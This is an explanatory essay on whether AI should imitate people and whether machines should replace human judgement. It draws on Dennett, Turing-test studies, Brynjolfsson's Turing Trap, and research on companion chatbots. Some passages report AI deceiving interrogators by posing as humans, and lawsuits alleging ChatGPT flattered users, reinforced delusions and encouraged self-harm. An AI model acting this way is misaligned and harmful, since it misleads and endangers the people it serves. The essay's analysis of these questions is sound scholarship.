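# Should AI imitate human intelligence, and should machines replace human judgement?

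## What is the difference between imitating human intelligence and replacing human judgement?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines to do things that people do with their minds, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or working out whether a borrower will repay. People often confuse two questions about AI. The first, about design, is whether engineers should try to copy human intelligence or use whatever method works. The second, about authority, is whether a bank or hospital that has such a machine should let its output settle what happens or have a person decide.

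Whether AI should imitate human intelligence is a separate question from whether machines should replace human judgement. A company can build a machine that talks exactly like a person without letting it decide anything, or it can let a crude formula decide who gets a mortgage. Some people conclude that worrying about human-like machines distracts from the danger, which is handing over decisions.

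### Dennett's claim

The best-known statement of that view comes from a short essay that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote for the website Edge in 2015. Dennett was criticising the idea of the "Singularity", the hypothetical moment when AI outstrips its makers and takes over. He granted that it was possible in principle but thought that it drew attention away from a nearer problem. He concluded that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Another version of the text, Edge's *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, describes the machines as clueless "in almost all regards", which allows that they may be brilliant at one thing.

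Dennett argued that people surrender control through a series of small, sensible steps rather than one big decision. They use calculators for long sums because calculators are faster than working on paper and almost never wrong, and they use satellite navigation because it keeps track of a driver's position better than the driver can. Doctors take a larger step when they rely on diagnostic software. Dennett held that if IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, turned out to diagnose better than human experts, doctors would have a moral obligation to use its results. He saw nothing wrong with handing over tedious mental work, provided that people don't overestimate what the machine understands and don't let their own skills decline.

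A "clueless" machine may still be excellent at its job. In NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* (2017), the philosopher Alva Noë recounts Dennett's idea that Charles Darwin and Alan Turing made the same discovery, that competence doesn't require comprehension. Natural selection produces eyes without foresight, and a computer calculates without understanding. But people who credit the machine with understanding won't notice when it has left the range in which it works. Dennett warns in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, in a passage quoted by Maden (2024) in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, that people will "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools" and hand over authority too early.

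In 2015, Dennett objected to giving machines authority beyond their competence. His objection allows machines to make decisions they are competent to make, so it is narrower than the claim that imitation is fine and delegation is dangerous. Which decisions can be handed over also changes as machines improve. Dennett's benchmark was Watson, and language models can now do far more than Watson could, so some decisions that were premature to hand over then may not be now.

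Dennett never fully approved of imitation either. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) called humanoid touches in software "false advertising" and wanted AI to consist of "tools, not colleagues". His tone was much darker by 2023, in an essay for *The Atlantic* that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces in part. He described "counterfeit people", programs that pass for human beings online, as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and called for a ban on making them. The philosopher most associated with the claim thus came to reject the half about imitation, at least for machines that pose as people.

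### What a machine can imitate

Part of the confusion comes from the word "imitation", which covers three different projects.

A researcher can try to imitate how people think. According to Edge's essay, this work was called cognitive simulation in the early days of AI and counted as psychology done by computer. When Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built their General Problem Solver around 1960, they wanted more than correct answers, so they compared the order and timing of its steps with those of people working on the same problems. In a project like that, a program that makes a recognisably human mistake is a success, though an engineer would see only a mistake.

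Engineers more often try to imitate what people can do, by whatever method works. Translation software has to produce a good translation, whether or not it works the way a translator's mind does. Dennett thought the breakthroughs of the early 2010s came largely from no longer imitating human thought processes and instead mining huge amounts of data for patterns.

A machine can also imitate how people appear, with a warm voice, the word "I" and apparent concern. This is often the easiest kind of imitation. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, and was dismayed when people took its replies for a serious conversation. A machine can have human abilities without seeming human, or the reverse, but Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, tests both at once.

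"Human-like AI" here means AI built to reproduce what people can do, or to seem like a person. This is a matter of degree, and the term fits when the AI's range of abilities is broad or its manner is personal. A pocket calculator does sums that clerks once did for a living, but it isn't human-like because it reproduces only one human ability.

### What it means for a machine to decide

Judgement here means deciding a particular case by weighing reasons and values when no fixed rule settles the matter in advance. A judge uses it to choose between prison and probation for a thief with three small children, while a cashier checking that a customer is over 18 uses little or none.

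Delegation means letting a machine's output settle what happens, with no person deciding the case. Saying that a machine "decides" means only this, and doesn't imply that the machine has a mind. Delegation and the loss of judgement don't always go together. A ticket barrier opens or stays shut without a person deciding, yet it replaces very little judgement, because the rule about valid tickets already determines the outcome.

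Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which helps show where the machine's role ends and the person's begins. In lending, a model might predict a 12% chance of default and recommend a refusal. A person or a system then decides to refuse the loan, and the bank sends a letter. If a loan officer reads the recommendation and makes up their own mind, the bank has delegated a calculation and kept the decision. That officer has the final say, meaning the authority to accept, change or reject the machine's proposal before it takes effect.

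A machine can replace human judgement without using AI or imitating a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that automated decision-making can run on predefined rules. One of its examples is the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used in 2020 to standardise British school-leavers' grades using their schools' past results. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

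### Why the two are independent

Put human-likeness on one side and decision-making on the other, and every combination turns out to exist or to be easy to build.

| | Its output settles the case | It decides nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | A language-model agent that reads insurance claims, writes to customers and pays or refuses | A companion chatbot |
| **Not human-like** | A credit score that rejects loan applicants automatically | A calculator |

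The companion chatbot may be the most human-like system in the table, but it has no authority over anyone. A credit score is a number with a cut-off, and falling below that cut-off can prevent someone from getting a house.

The insurer Allianz has a system in Australia called Project Nemo for claims about food that spoils when storms cut the power. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven specialised AI agents do everything from checking coverage to looking for fraud, and then a person makes the final decision on the payout. If Allianz let the software make that decision, it would be delegating human judgement to a machine, even though the software would be no cleverer or more human than before. Allianz has already moved in that direction with pet insurance in Germany, where fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, according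 to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The software there reads invoices, compares them with the policy and passes uncertain cases to people.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capabilities. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without anyone checking its results.

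Imitating intelligence and replacing judgement are logically independent, but they may still influence each other. Feng and colleagues accept that capability may affect autonomy. This seems right, since nobody would delegate claims to a machine that can't read them. Appearance may matter too. Dennett worried that humanoid touches "enchant and disarm the uninitiated", who then trust the system more than they should. Imitation might therefore turn out to be one of the main causes of careless delegation.

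### How much a person can be involved

Many arrangements lie between a person deciding everything and a machine deciding everything, and three are common. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. In the loosest arrangement, people only set the rules beforehand and audit the results afterwards.

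Suppose a self-employed plumber asks a bank for €15,000 to replace a van. The bank's model estimates a 12% chance that she won't repay, and the bank's cut-off is 10%. Her income fell last year because she broke her wrist and couldn't work for four months. The model's data include the fall in income but not the injury that caused it.

With a human in the loop, the model recommends refusal and a loan officer makes the decision. At best, the officer rings her, hears about the wrist, reckons that her income will recover and approves the loan. But if the same officer has 200 files a day and a manager who dislikes exceptions, the officer will probably click "refuse" without ringing her. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term it takes from a 2019 paper by Ben Wagner, because a person signs the decision but the machine's recommendation determines it. The EDPS describes a Polish system that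 sorted job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally override the classifications, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so.

With a human on the loop, the refusal goes out within seconds. An officer watches a screen of refusals and can stop or reverse any of them. The plumber's case looks like hundreds of others, so the officer has no reason to open it unless something flags it. Whether watching makes any difference depends on how much time the officer has and what the screen shows.

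In a bank where people only set rules and audit, a credit committee chose the 10% cut-off last spring and auditors check a sample of cases every quarter. The auditors may well notice that the model treats every drop in income alike, and tell the bank to start asking for reasons. That would help next year's applicants, but people have still only exercised judgement about borrowers in general, not about this applicant. She might still get a person to look at the refusal afterwards. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that EU data protection law lets people who face a significant decision made solely by automated means obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

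Organisations use these labels loosely. The European Commission counts involvement in a system's design as part of being "on the loop", and has a further category, "human-in-command", for the power to oversee the whole system and decide whether and when to use it. Allianz calls its oversight "human-in-the-loop", but explains that designated people monitor the AI and can intervene, which is "on the loop" by the definitions above. Readers therefore need to know what the human does, and when, to judge a promise of "human oversight".

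There are also finer scales, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI agents, traces back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment by remote control. The framework adopts five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed, in which the user's role goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The approver level falls between the arrangements in the plumber's story, because the agent acts alone except in specified risky situations, when it must ask.

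More human involvement isn't automatically better. The European Commission says that intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, and the EDPS (2026) checklist allows lighter oversight where the risk to people is low. For example, few customers would want to wait a week for a person to approve a refund for spoiled food.

### Two claims to test

The view that imitation is harmless and delegation is the danger joins two claims that could fare quite differently against the evidence.

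One claim is that imitation is harmless in itself. The best test is a machine that is human-like but decides nothing. If a companion chatbot harms the person who talks to it, the harm can't be blamed on delegation. The case is less clear when a machine's friendly manner causes harm by leading people to delegate too much. That wouldn't strictly refute the claim, but it would make the claim poor advice for a designer.

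The other claim is that delegating decisions without human involvement is harmful in itself. "Without human involvement" has to mean that no person decided the case, since somebody always bought the system and switched it on. A list of dreadful automated decisions won't establish the claim, because people make dreadful decisions too. Testing it requires comparing the machine's decisions with what people would have decided, especially in cases where the machine does as well or better. If the harm vanishes in those cases, the problem was incompetence, as Dennett said in 2015, and better machines will reduce it. If something is still wrong, perhaps because nobody can answer for the decision or because people have forgotten how to make it, better machines won't help. Weizenbaum and the papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* both hold that some decisions call for a person however well a machine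 performs.

AI can be dangerous without imitating human intelligence or replacing human judgement. Dennett quotes a warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that a person or group may use machines that are "helpless by themselves" to increase their control over everyone else. Such a machine need not resemble a person, and a person may well be making every decision.

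## Is human-like intelligence the right goal for AI?

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing described a game that strongly influenced the idea that AI should aim at human-like intelligence. Researchers have since argued over whether this is a good goal. Economists have joined the debate more recently, because machines with human abilities can also do people's jobs.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. He thought it absurd to answer the original question by studying how people use the word "think", since that would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, who are out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's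 place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. In most later versions, the interrogator tries to tell a person from a machine.

Players in Turing's imitation game type their messages, so looks and voices don't affect the result. Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Conversation can also cover almost any subject, from sonnets to chess. He compared the game to an oral exam that tests whether a student understands something or has only memorised it.

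Turing knew that the imitation game put machines at a disadvantage, because a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it needn't trouble anyone if a machine did play well. The game can therefore provide evidence that a machine thinks, but little evidence that it doesn't.

The game also penalises machines for being too good. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine would have to make mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy at arithmetic would give it away.

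### How current models do

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitating particular individuals, points out that this figure was a separate forecast, although people often treat it as the pass mark. When an interrogator must choose between one person and one machine, the natural pass mark is 50%, where the interrogator does no better than chance.

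Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of this kind with students and people recruited online. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Some models received only a short explanation of the game. Others also received instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

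| System | With a character to play | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot | – | 23% |

When GPT-4.5 played a character, interrogators were right only 27% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation should leave them right 50% of the time, as guessing would. They must have had a mistaken idea of how people chat, and GPT-4.5 matched that idea better than the real people did. Even when GPT-4.5 had no character, interrogators were right only 64% of the time, which meets Turing's forecast, though about 25 years later than he predicted.

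Interrogators still often mistook AI for a human when they had more time. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports a follow-up by Jones and Bergen with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, in which interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and ELIZA 17%. Using a smaller language didn't help much either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the model. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the judges could tell the model from a human.

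The interrogators' methods make the results a weaker measure of intelligence. According to Dolan, most of them made small talk, and they tended to take typos, gaps in knowledge and an informal manner as signs of a human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". A model that passes can sound like a person, but that doesn't settle whether it has a mind, whatever its users believe.

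### The case for copying people

The simplest argument for pursuing human-like intelligence is that people show it is possible. Nobody can be sure that a machine could have an ability that no creature has had, but a five-year-old who follows a story proves that a physical thing can follow stories. Brynjolfsson (2022) notes in *The Turing Trap*, an essay mostly critical of the goal, that this makes human abilities tempting research projects, because a professor can give a student a task that people have already shown to be feasible and useful.

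The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson also thinks that human-like intelligence would be more robust. Specialised systems often improve quickly at a narrow task but then fail when something unusual happens, whereas people handle unusual situations well. A machine with roughly human abilities can also use stairs, door handles, tax forms and office software as they are, because they were designed for people, while another kind of machine may need somebody to rebuild its surroundings. And trying to build a mind teaches researchers about their own, as Newell and Simon hoped their General Problem Solver would.

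These arguments support different goals. The existence of people proves that general intelligence is possible, but copying them may not be the easiest way to build it. Robustness is a reason to want a broad range of abilities, but a machine could have those without being anything like a person. Only the argument from self-understanding requires a machine that works the way people do, and a psychologist's model of human thinking may be no use to a bank because it would reproduce human mistakes.

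### The comparison with flight

Hayes and Ford (1995) argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that AI researchers should abandon Turing's test as a goal. They thought it was a badly designed experiment, because a machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference, which depends on how clever the judge is and how hard the judge looks. They also complained that the test couldn't measure partial progress. Worst of all, the machine has to persuade the judge that its human rival is the machine, so its makers must teach it to hide its inhuman talents and manage the impression it gives, which would make it "an artificial con artist". One winner of the Loebner competition, a contest based on the test, sometimes made deliberate typing mistakes and corrected them at human typing speed. Some judges there took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-written paragraphs full of information.

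Thirty years later, the complaint about partial progress looks wrong, since Jones and Bergen's percentages separate strong systems from weak ones. The complaint about con artists seems stronger, because Jones himself calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and GPT-4.5 won it by pretending to be a shy young person.

Hayes and Ford's more general argument compares AI with flight. Early builders of flying machines added beaks and flapping wings because birds were the only example they had. Hayes and Ford think it is sensible to copy as many features as possible when nobody knows which ones matter, but progress came when builders stopped copying birds. The Wright brothers broke flight into separate problems, such as lift, power-to-weight ratio and control of pitch and yaw, and solved them one at a time with box kites and launch catapults. Engineers discovered the aerofoil, the wing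 shape that produces lift, by experimenting with artificial flyers, and only afterwards could people recognise one in a gull's wing. Giving up on imitation therefore helped people understand how birds fly. Aeroplanes still can't land on a branch or pass for birds, but that hardly counts against them.

The comparison with flight has a weakness. An engineer can measure lift without referring to birds, but often the only way to judge a summary or a tactful reply is to compare it with what people do. Hayes and Ford also suggested that human conversation might always be beyond computers. Machines managed it within about 30 years by learning from enormous amounts of human writing, without the general science of cognition that Hayes and Ford hoped for. They were more far-sighted about methods. Some of their colleagues didn't count statistical analysis of large collections of text as AI, but Hayes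 and Ford told them to try whatever works.

### Machines that extend people

Hayes and Ford wanted machines to amplify human thinking as hydraulic power amplifies muscle. This is augmentation, where machines help people do more, as opposed to automation, where machines do the task in their place.

Licklider (1960) had proposed a version of the idea 35 years earlier in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, based partly on a diary of his working hours that he kept for several months in 1957. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he spent hours plotting graphs that took him seconds to understand. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical effort it would take.

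Licklider therefore wanted computers to do the searching, calculating and plotting, while people set goals, proposed hypotheses and judged the results. People would also handle the very unlikely situations that no program covered. The computer would respond quickly enough for a person to think through a problem in conversation with it, but computers in 1960 were too expensive to reserve for one person.

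In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) similarly aimed to increase a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He was thinking of diplomats and lawyers as well as scientists. He described a way of working in which hunches and a human "feel for a situation" coexist with high-powered electronic aids.

Neither the diary nor Engelbart's framework shows that people and machines will always do better together. Licklider thought it quite possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most things, and he proposed his partnership for the "fairly long interim" before that. An Air Force study group had guessed that by 1980 machines alone would be able to do much of the thinking that mattered to the military. That left about 15 years to use the partnership, though Licklider added that it might be 10 or 500. He also wrote that people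 would set the goals "at least in the early years". If augmentation is worthwhile only because people are still better at some of the work, the case for it weakens as machines improve.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson offers a reason to prefer augmentation that doesn't depend on people being better. His argument is about power, and it begins with wages.

Suppose an insurance clerk costs €30 an hour, and software that handles claims just as well costs €5 for the same amount of work. The clerk can no longer ask for much more than €5, because the insurer can use the software. The more closely the software replicates the clerk's work, the stronger this effect is. If the software instead helps the clerk settle difficult claims that nobody could settle before, the insurer needs the clerk more and may have to pay more. Brynjolfsson thinks augmentation has mattered more than automation for most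 of the past two centuries, and points out that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820.

The clerk also loses influence. Economists who study incomplete contracts, which can't provide for every situation, have found that whoever controls an indispensable asset has bargaining power. An experienced clerk knows which storm claims look suspicious, and the employer can't take that knowledge from the clerk and sell it. Once the knowledge is in software, someone can own it, copy it and gather it in one place. Workers who were indispensable then lose both their higher pay and their say in how the business is run.

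Brynjolfsson then turns from firms to politics. A fully automated economy could be rich enough to support everyone, and a government could in principle share out the proceeds. But people whose work nobody needs can't threaten to withhold it, so they'd be in a weak position if those who control the technology decided to give them less. Concentrated wealth also tends to bring political power. People would then be trapped, because they'd have lost the means by which they might have improved their situation. The later discussion of what people lose when they stop deciding covers the larger question of whether they would also lose influence over public institutions.

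His supporting example is free trade. Economists promised that trade would make countries richer and that the winners could compensate the losers. The winners did get richer, but as they gained power they went back on the promise of compensation. This analogy isn't evidence about AI, but it shows why "the government can redistribute the money" isn't a complete answer.

This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it, because researchers like tasks that people can already do, managers like cutting their wage bills, and the tax system can favour machines. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson wants governments to remove the extra incentives to automate, though he doesn't want to slow technology down. He also wants researchers to replace Turing's test with benchmarks for things that no person could do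 alone.

He also considers imitation unambitious. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, including herding sheep, weaving tunics and chanting over the sick, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and unlimited clay pots, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services rather than cheaper versions of old ones.

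### Whose skill the machine replaces

Brynjolfsson's argument applies to any machine that does what workers do, whether or not it resembles them. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023), a Brookings Institution policy brief, opens with the example of the automatic telephone switch. An undertaker named Almon Strowger invented it in the 19th century, allegedly because a local operator was sending his customers' calls to her husband, a rival undertaker. The switch did not resemble a human operator, but it almost eliminated a job that had once employed over 200,000 Americans.

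Agrawal and colleagues don't dispute that automation can hurt the worker whose skill the machine copies. They argue that it can help other workers, and that the others may be far more numerous. In their model a job has two tasks, and a firm's output is the smaller of the amounts done on each:

Y = min(y₁, y₂)

Suppose a job consists of task 1, which requires a rare skill, and task 2, which anyone can do. A firm can hire from three workers with two hours each, only one of whom has the skill. At first it hires only the skilled worker, who spends an hour on each task and produces one unit. The other two each earn 0.8 units elsewhere. Now a machine can do task 1 at a cost of 0.4 per unit produced, but splitting the job between machine and worker wastes a quarter of the output. Each of the three workers can spend both hours on task 2 and produce 1.5 units. For each worker, the firm pays 0.6 for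 the machine and has 0.9 left. If competition for workers pushes pay up to 0.9, the two unskilled workers gain, while the skilled one, who might have earned as much as 1 before, loses a little.

If all the workers had the rare skill to begin with, nobody would gain. With these numbers, the firm wouldn't find the machine worth adopting, but it could threaten to adopt it to hold down pay, which is a small example of the Turing Trap. Whether a machine causes the trap or the "transformation" depends largely on how many people had the skill it replaces.

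London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Phone maps made that knowledge free. Agrawal and colleagues say that taxi drivers' wages fell as a result, but far more people could now do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber. In a call centre that Brynjolfsson himself studied with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, software suggested replies to workers as they dealt with customers. The newest and least productive workers improved substantially, while the best gained little or nothing. By contrast, personal computers, which came out of Engelbart's tradition of augmentation, widened inequality by making highly educated workers more productive and displacing clerical workers.

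This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that augmentation is always good for workers and automation always bad, but it is weaker as reassurance. Agrawal and colleagues admit that the owners of AI may have enough market power to keep the gains. Their model also needs a second task that people still have to do. Phone maps created work for Uber drivers because somebody had to drive, but a self-driving car would remove that task too. In 2022 Brynjolfsson reported that he and his colleagues had analysed 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. The more occupations there are in which machines can do every task, the stronger his argument will look.

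### How far language models are imitators

Turing suggested that instead of programming an adult mind, engineers should build a simple child-like machine and teach it. Rewards would make it more likely to repeat whatever it had just done, and punishments less likely. But he saw that teaching by reward and punishment alone would be very slow, because each one conveys at most one bit of information. A child who had to learn a poem this way would be punished for a great many wrong guesses. So the machine would also need a language in which the teacher could tell it things directly.

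Developers train today's language models in a roughly similar way, with language first and rewards later. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model reads a huge amount of text, most of it written by people, and at each point predicts what comes next. Given "The capital of Finland is", it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If it gave the true continuation a probability of p, its penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 if p was 50% and about 4.6 if p was 1%. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty.

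This is literally imitation. A model gets the best possible score when its probabilities match how often writers actually choose each continuation. If three in ten writers get a fact wrong in a given context, the best-scoring model gives the wrong version a 30% chance, even if it could work out the right one.

Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers, which is still imitation, and after that they use rewards. Sometimes the reward reflects which answers people prefer. For maths problems or code, it can depend on whether the answer is correct or the code works. The model makes many attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This reward doesn't depend on whether a person would have solved the problem the same way, so the model can go beyond the examples it started with.

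A system can even learn without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and Brynjolfsson quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who said it was so strong because "it hasn't learned from humans". But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. In most other areas, a model that started by guessing at random would almost never earn a reward, so it first has to learn from human text for its attempts to succeed occasionally.

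Mathematics in 2026 shows how far the combination can go. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when certain equations can be run backwards. The counterexample shows that the conjecture fails in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In November, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. No human had previously found either result, so the models could not have copied them. Both models still relied on mathematical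 ideas and notation that people had developed, and Alpöge guided the approach to the proof.

### What is left of the goal

Human performance is no longer a sensible upper limit for AI in fields where a machine can check the answer. Mathematicians, for example, would gain nothing from a model that imitated human mistakes.

Imitation makes sense when the goal is to model people. *Who are you?* discusses models built to stand in for particular individuals, which researchers usually assess by how closely the model's survey answers match the real person's. Such a model fails if it gives a wiser answer than the person would. Ordinary assistants need only enough human-likeness to understand what a user means by a vague request. GPT-4.5 passed for human 36% of the time when it wasn't given a character to play, which suggests that assistants can do this without passing for human.

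The difficult cases are tasks whose results no program can check. Software can verify a proof, but not whether a letter of condolence is kind or a prison sentence is fair. Developers have to rely on what people have written or what they say they prefer, so human performance remains the target for these tasks almost by default. A model trained this way will also learn some of those people's prejudices and mistakes.

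## Can imitation do harm by itself?

Companion chatbots are the best test of whether imitation by itself is harmless, because they imitate people without making decisions. People have confided in such programs since the 1960s.

### ELIZA

Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* how his program kept up a typed conversation with almost no information about the world. It scanned the user's sentence for keywords. Its largest dictionary had about 50 of them, each with a rank and a set of rules. A rule for the highest-ranked keyword cut the sentence into pieces and fitted some of them into a stock reply.

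Suppose a user types "My brother is getting married." ELIZA finds "my", and "brother" is on its list of family words, so it replies "Tell me more about your family." It also stores a copy of the sentence with "my" changed to "your". The user then types "Everybody will be staring at me." The word "everybody" has a high rank, because people who use it often have somebody particular in mind, so ELIZA asks "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Next the user types "Rain is forecast", which contains no keyword. ELIZA can reply "Please go on", or it can use the stored sentence and reply "Earlier you said your brother is getting married." The user may well think ELIZA is tactfully returning to the subject.

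Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the part of a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and credited the program with knowledge and insight they had supplied themselves. It was very hard to convince some of them that no human was typing. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

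The tendency to read understanding or feeling into a program's output is known as the ELIZA effect. The secretary's request suggests that it doesn't depend on ignorance. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions that would make ELIZA talk nonsense, because they wanted to keep the illusion going. Weizenbaum later wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His daughter Miriam thought he had missed the point, which was that his secretary needed somewhere to put her feelings. ELIZA showed that a simple program can produce the illusion, but it didn't show that the illusion left anyone worse off.

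### Emotional reliance on chatbots

The best test so far of whether a human-like manner causes harm is a randomised trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made five versions of one language model using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

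People who had a warm version grew more attached to it than people who had a cold one. On scales from 0 to 100, they were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and relied on the AI nearly 3 points more. But the warm version's lead in how engaging people found it fell from 11 points at the first session to 4 by the twentieth. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person develops this pattern.

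The warm versions made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing after a month. The trial shows that imitating a friend creates attachment without the benefits of friendship, but it does not show that this harms the average user. A month of short, supervised chats may also be too little to reveal serious harm. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and Kirk and colleagues calculate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway to that level.

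Longer and heavier use looks worse, though the evidence for that is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily involved with their chatbots reported lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with people in person. The associations were small. The researchers also measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced time with friends or people who had lost touch with friends turned to chatbots.

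In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how long to talk, so heavier use may not have been the cause. The researchers did randomly assign people to text or voice. For the same amount of use, people who talked to an expressive voice became less dependent than people who typed. They also used the chatbot for longer, about six minutes a day compared with four. A more human-like chatbot therefore doesn't always produce more dependence, although it may keep people talking.

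Chatbots also do some people good. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This relies on the students' own accounts, but it would be a large benefit to weigh against a few points of attachment. Other trials find little effect either way. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), three weeks of daily chats did not significantly change loneliness or social health compared with playing word games.

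Averages hide the people who rely on chatbots and also get relief from them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group of "satisfied dependents" who are less lonely but score higher for problematic use. It also recounts a study of Replika users who felt intense loss when the company changed the software or ended the relationship. One woman quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I don't have anyone else to turn to". It would be odd to blame the chatbot for her loneliness or to assume that taking it away would help her.

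### The lawsuits

The gravest alleged harms are now before the courts. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Iowa's attorney general, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), accused it of posing as a "fake friend". OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built age-specific protections, including parental controls and break reminders. Two days later the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against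 the company, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

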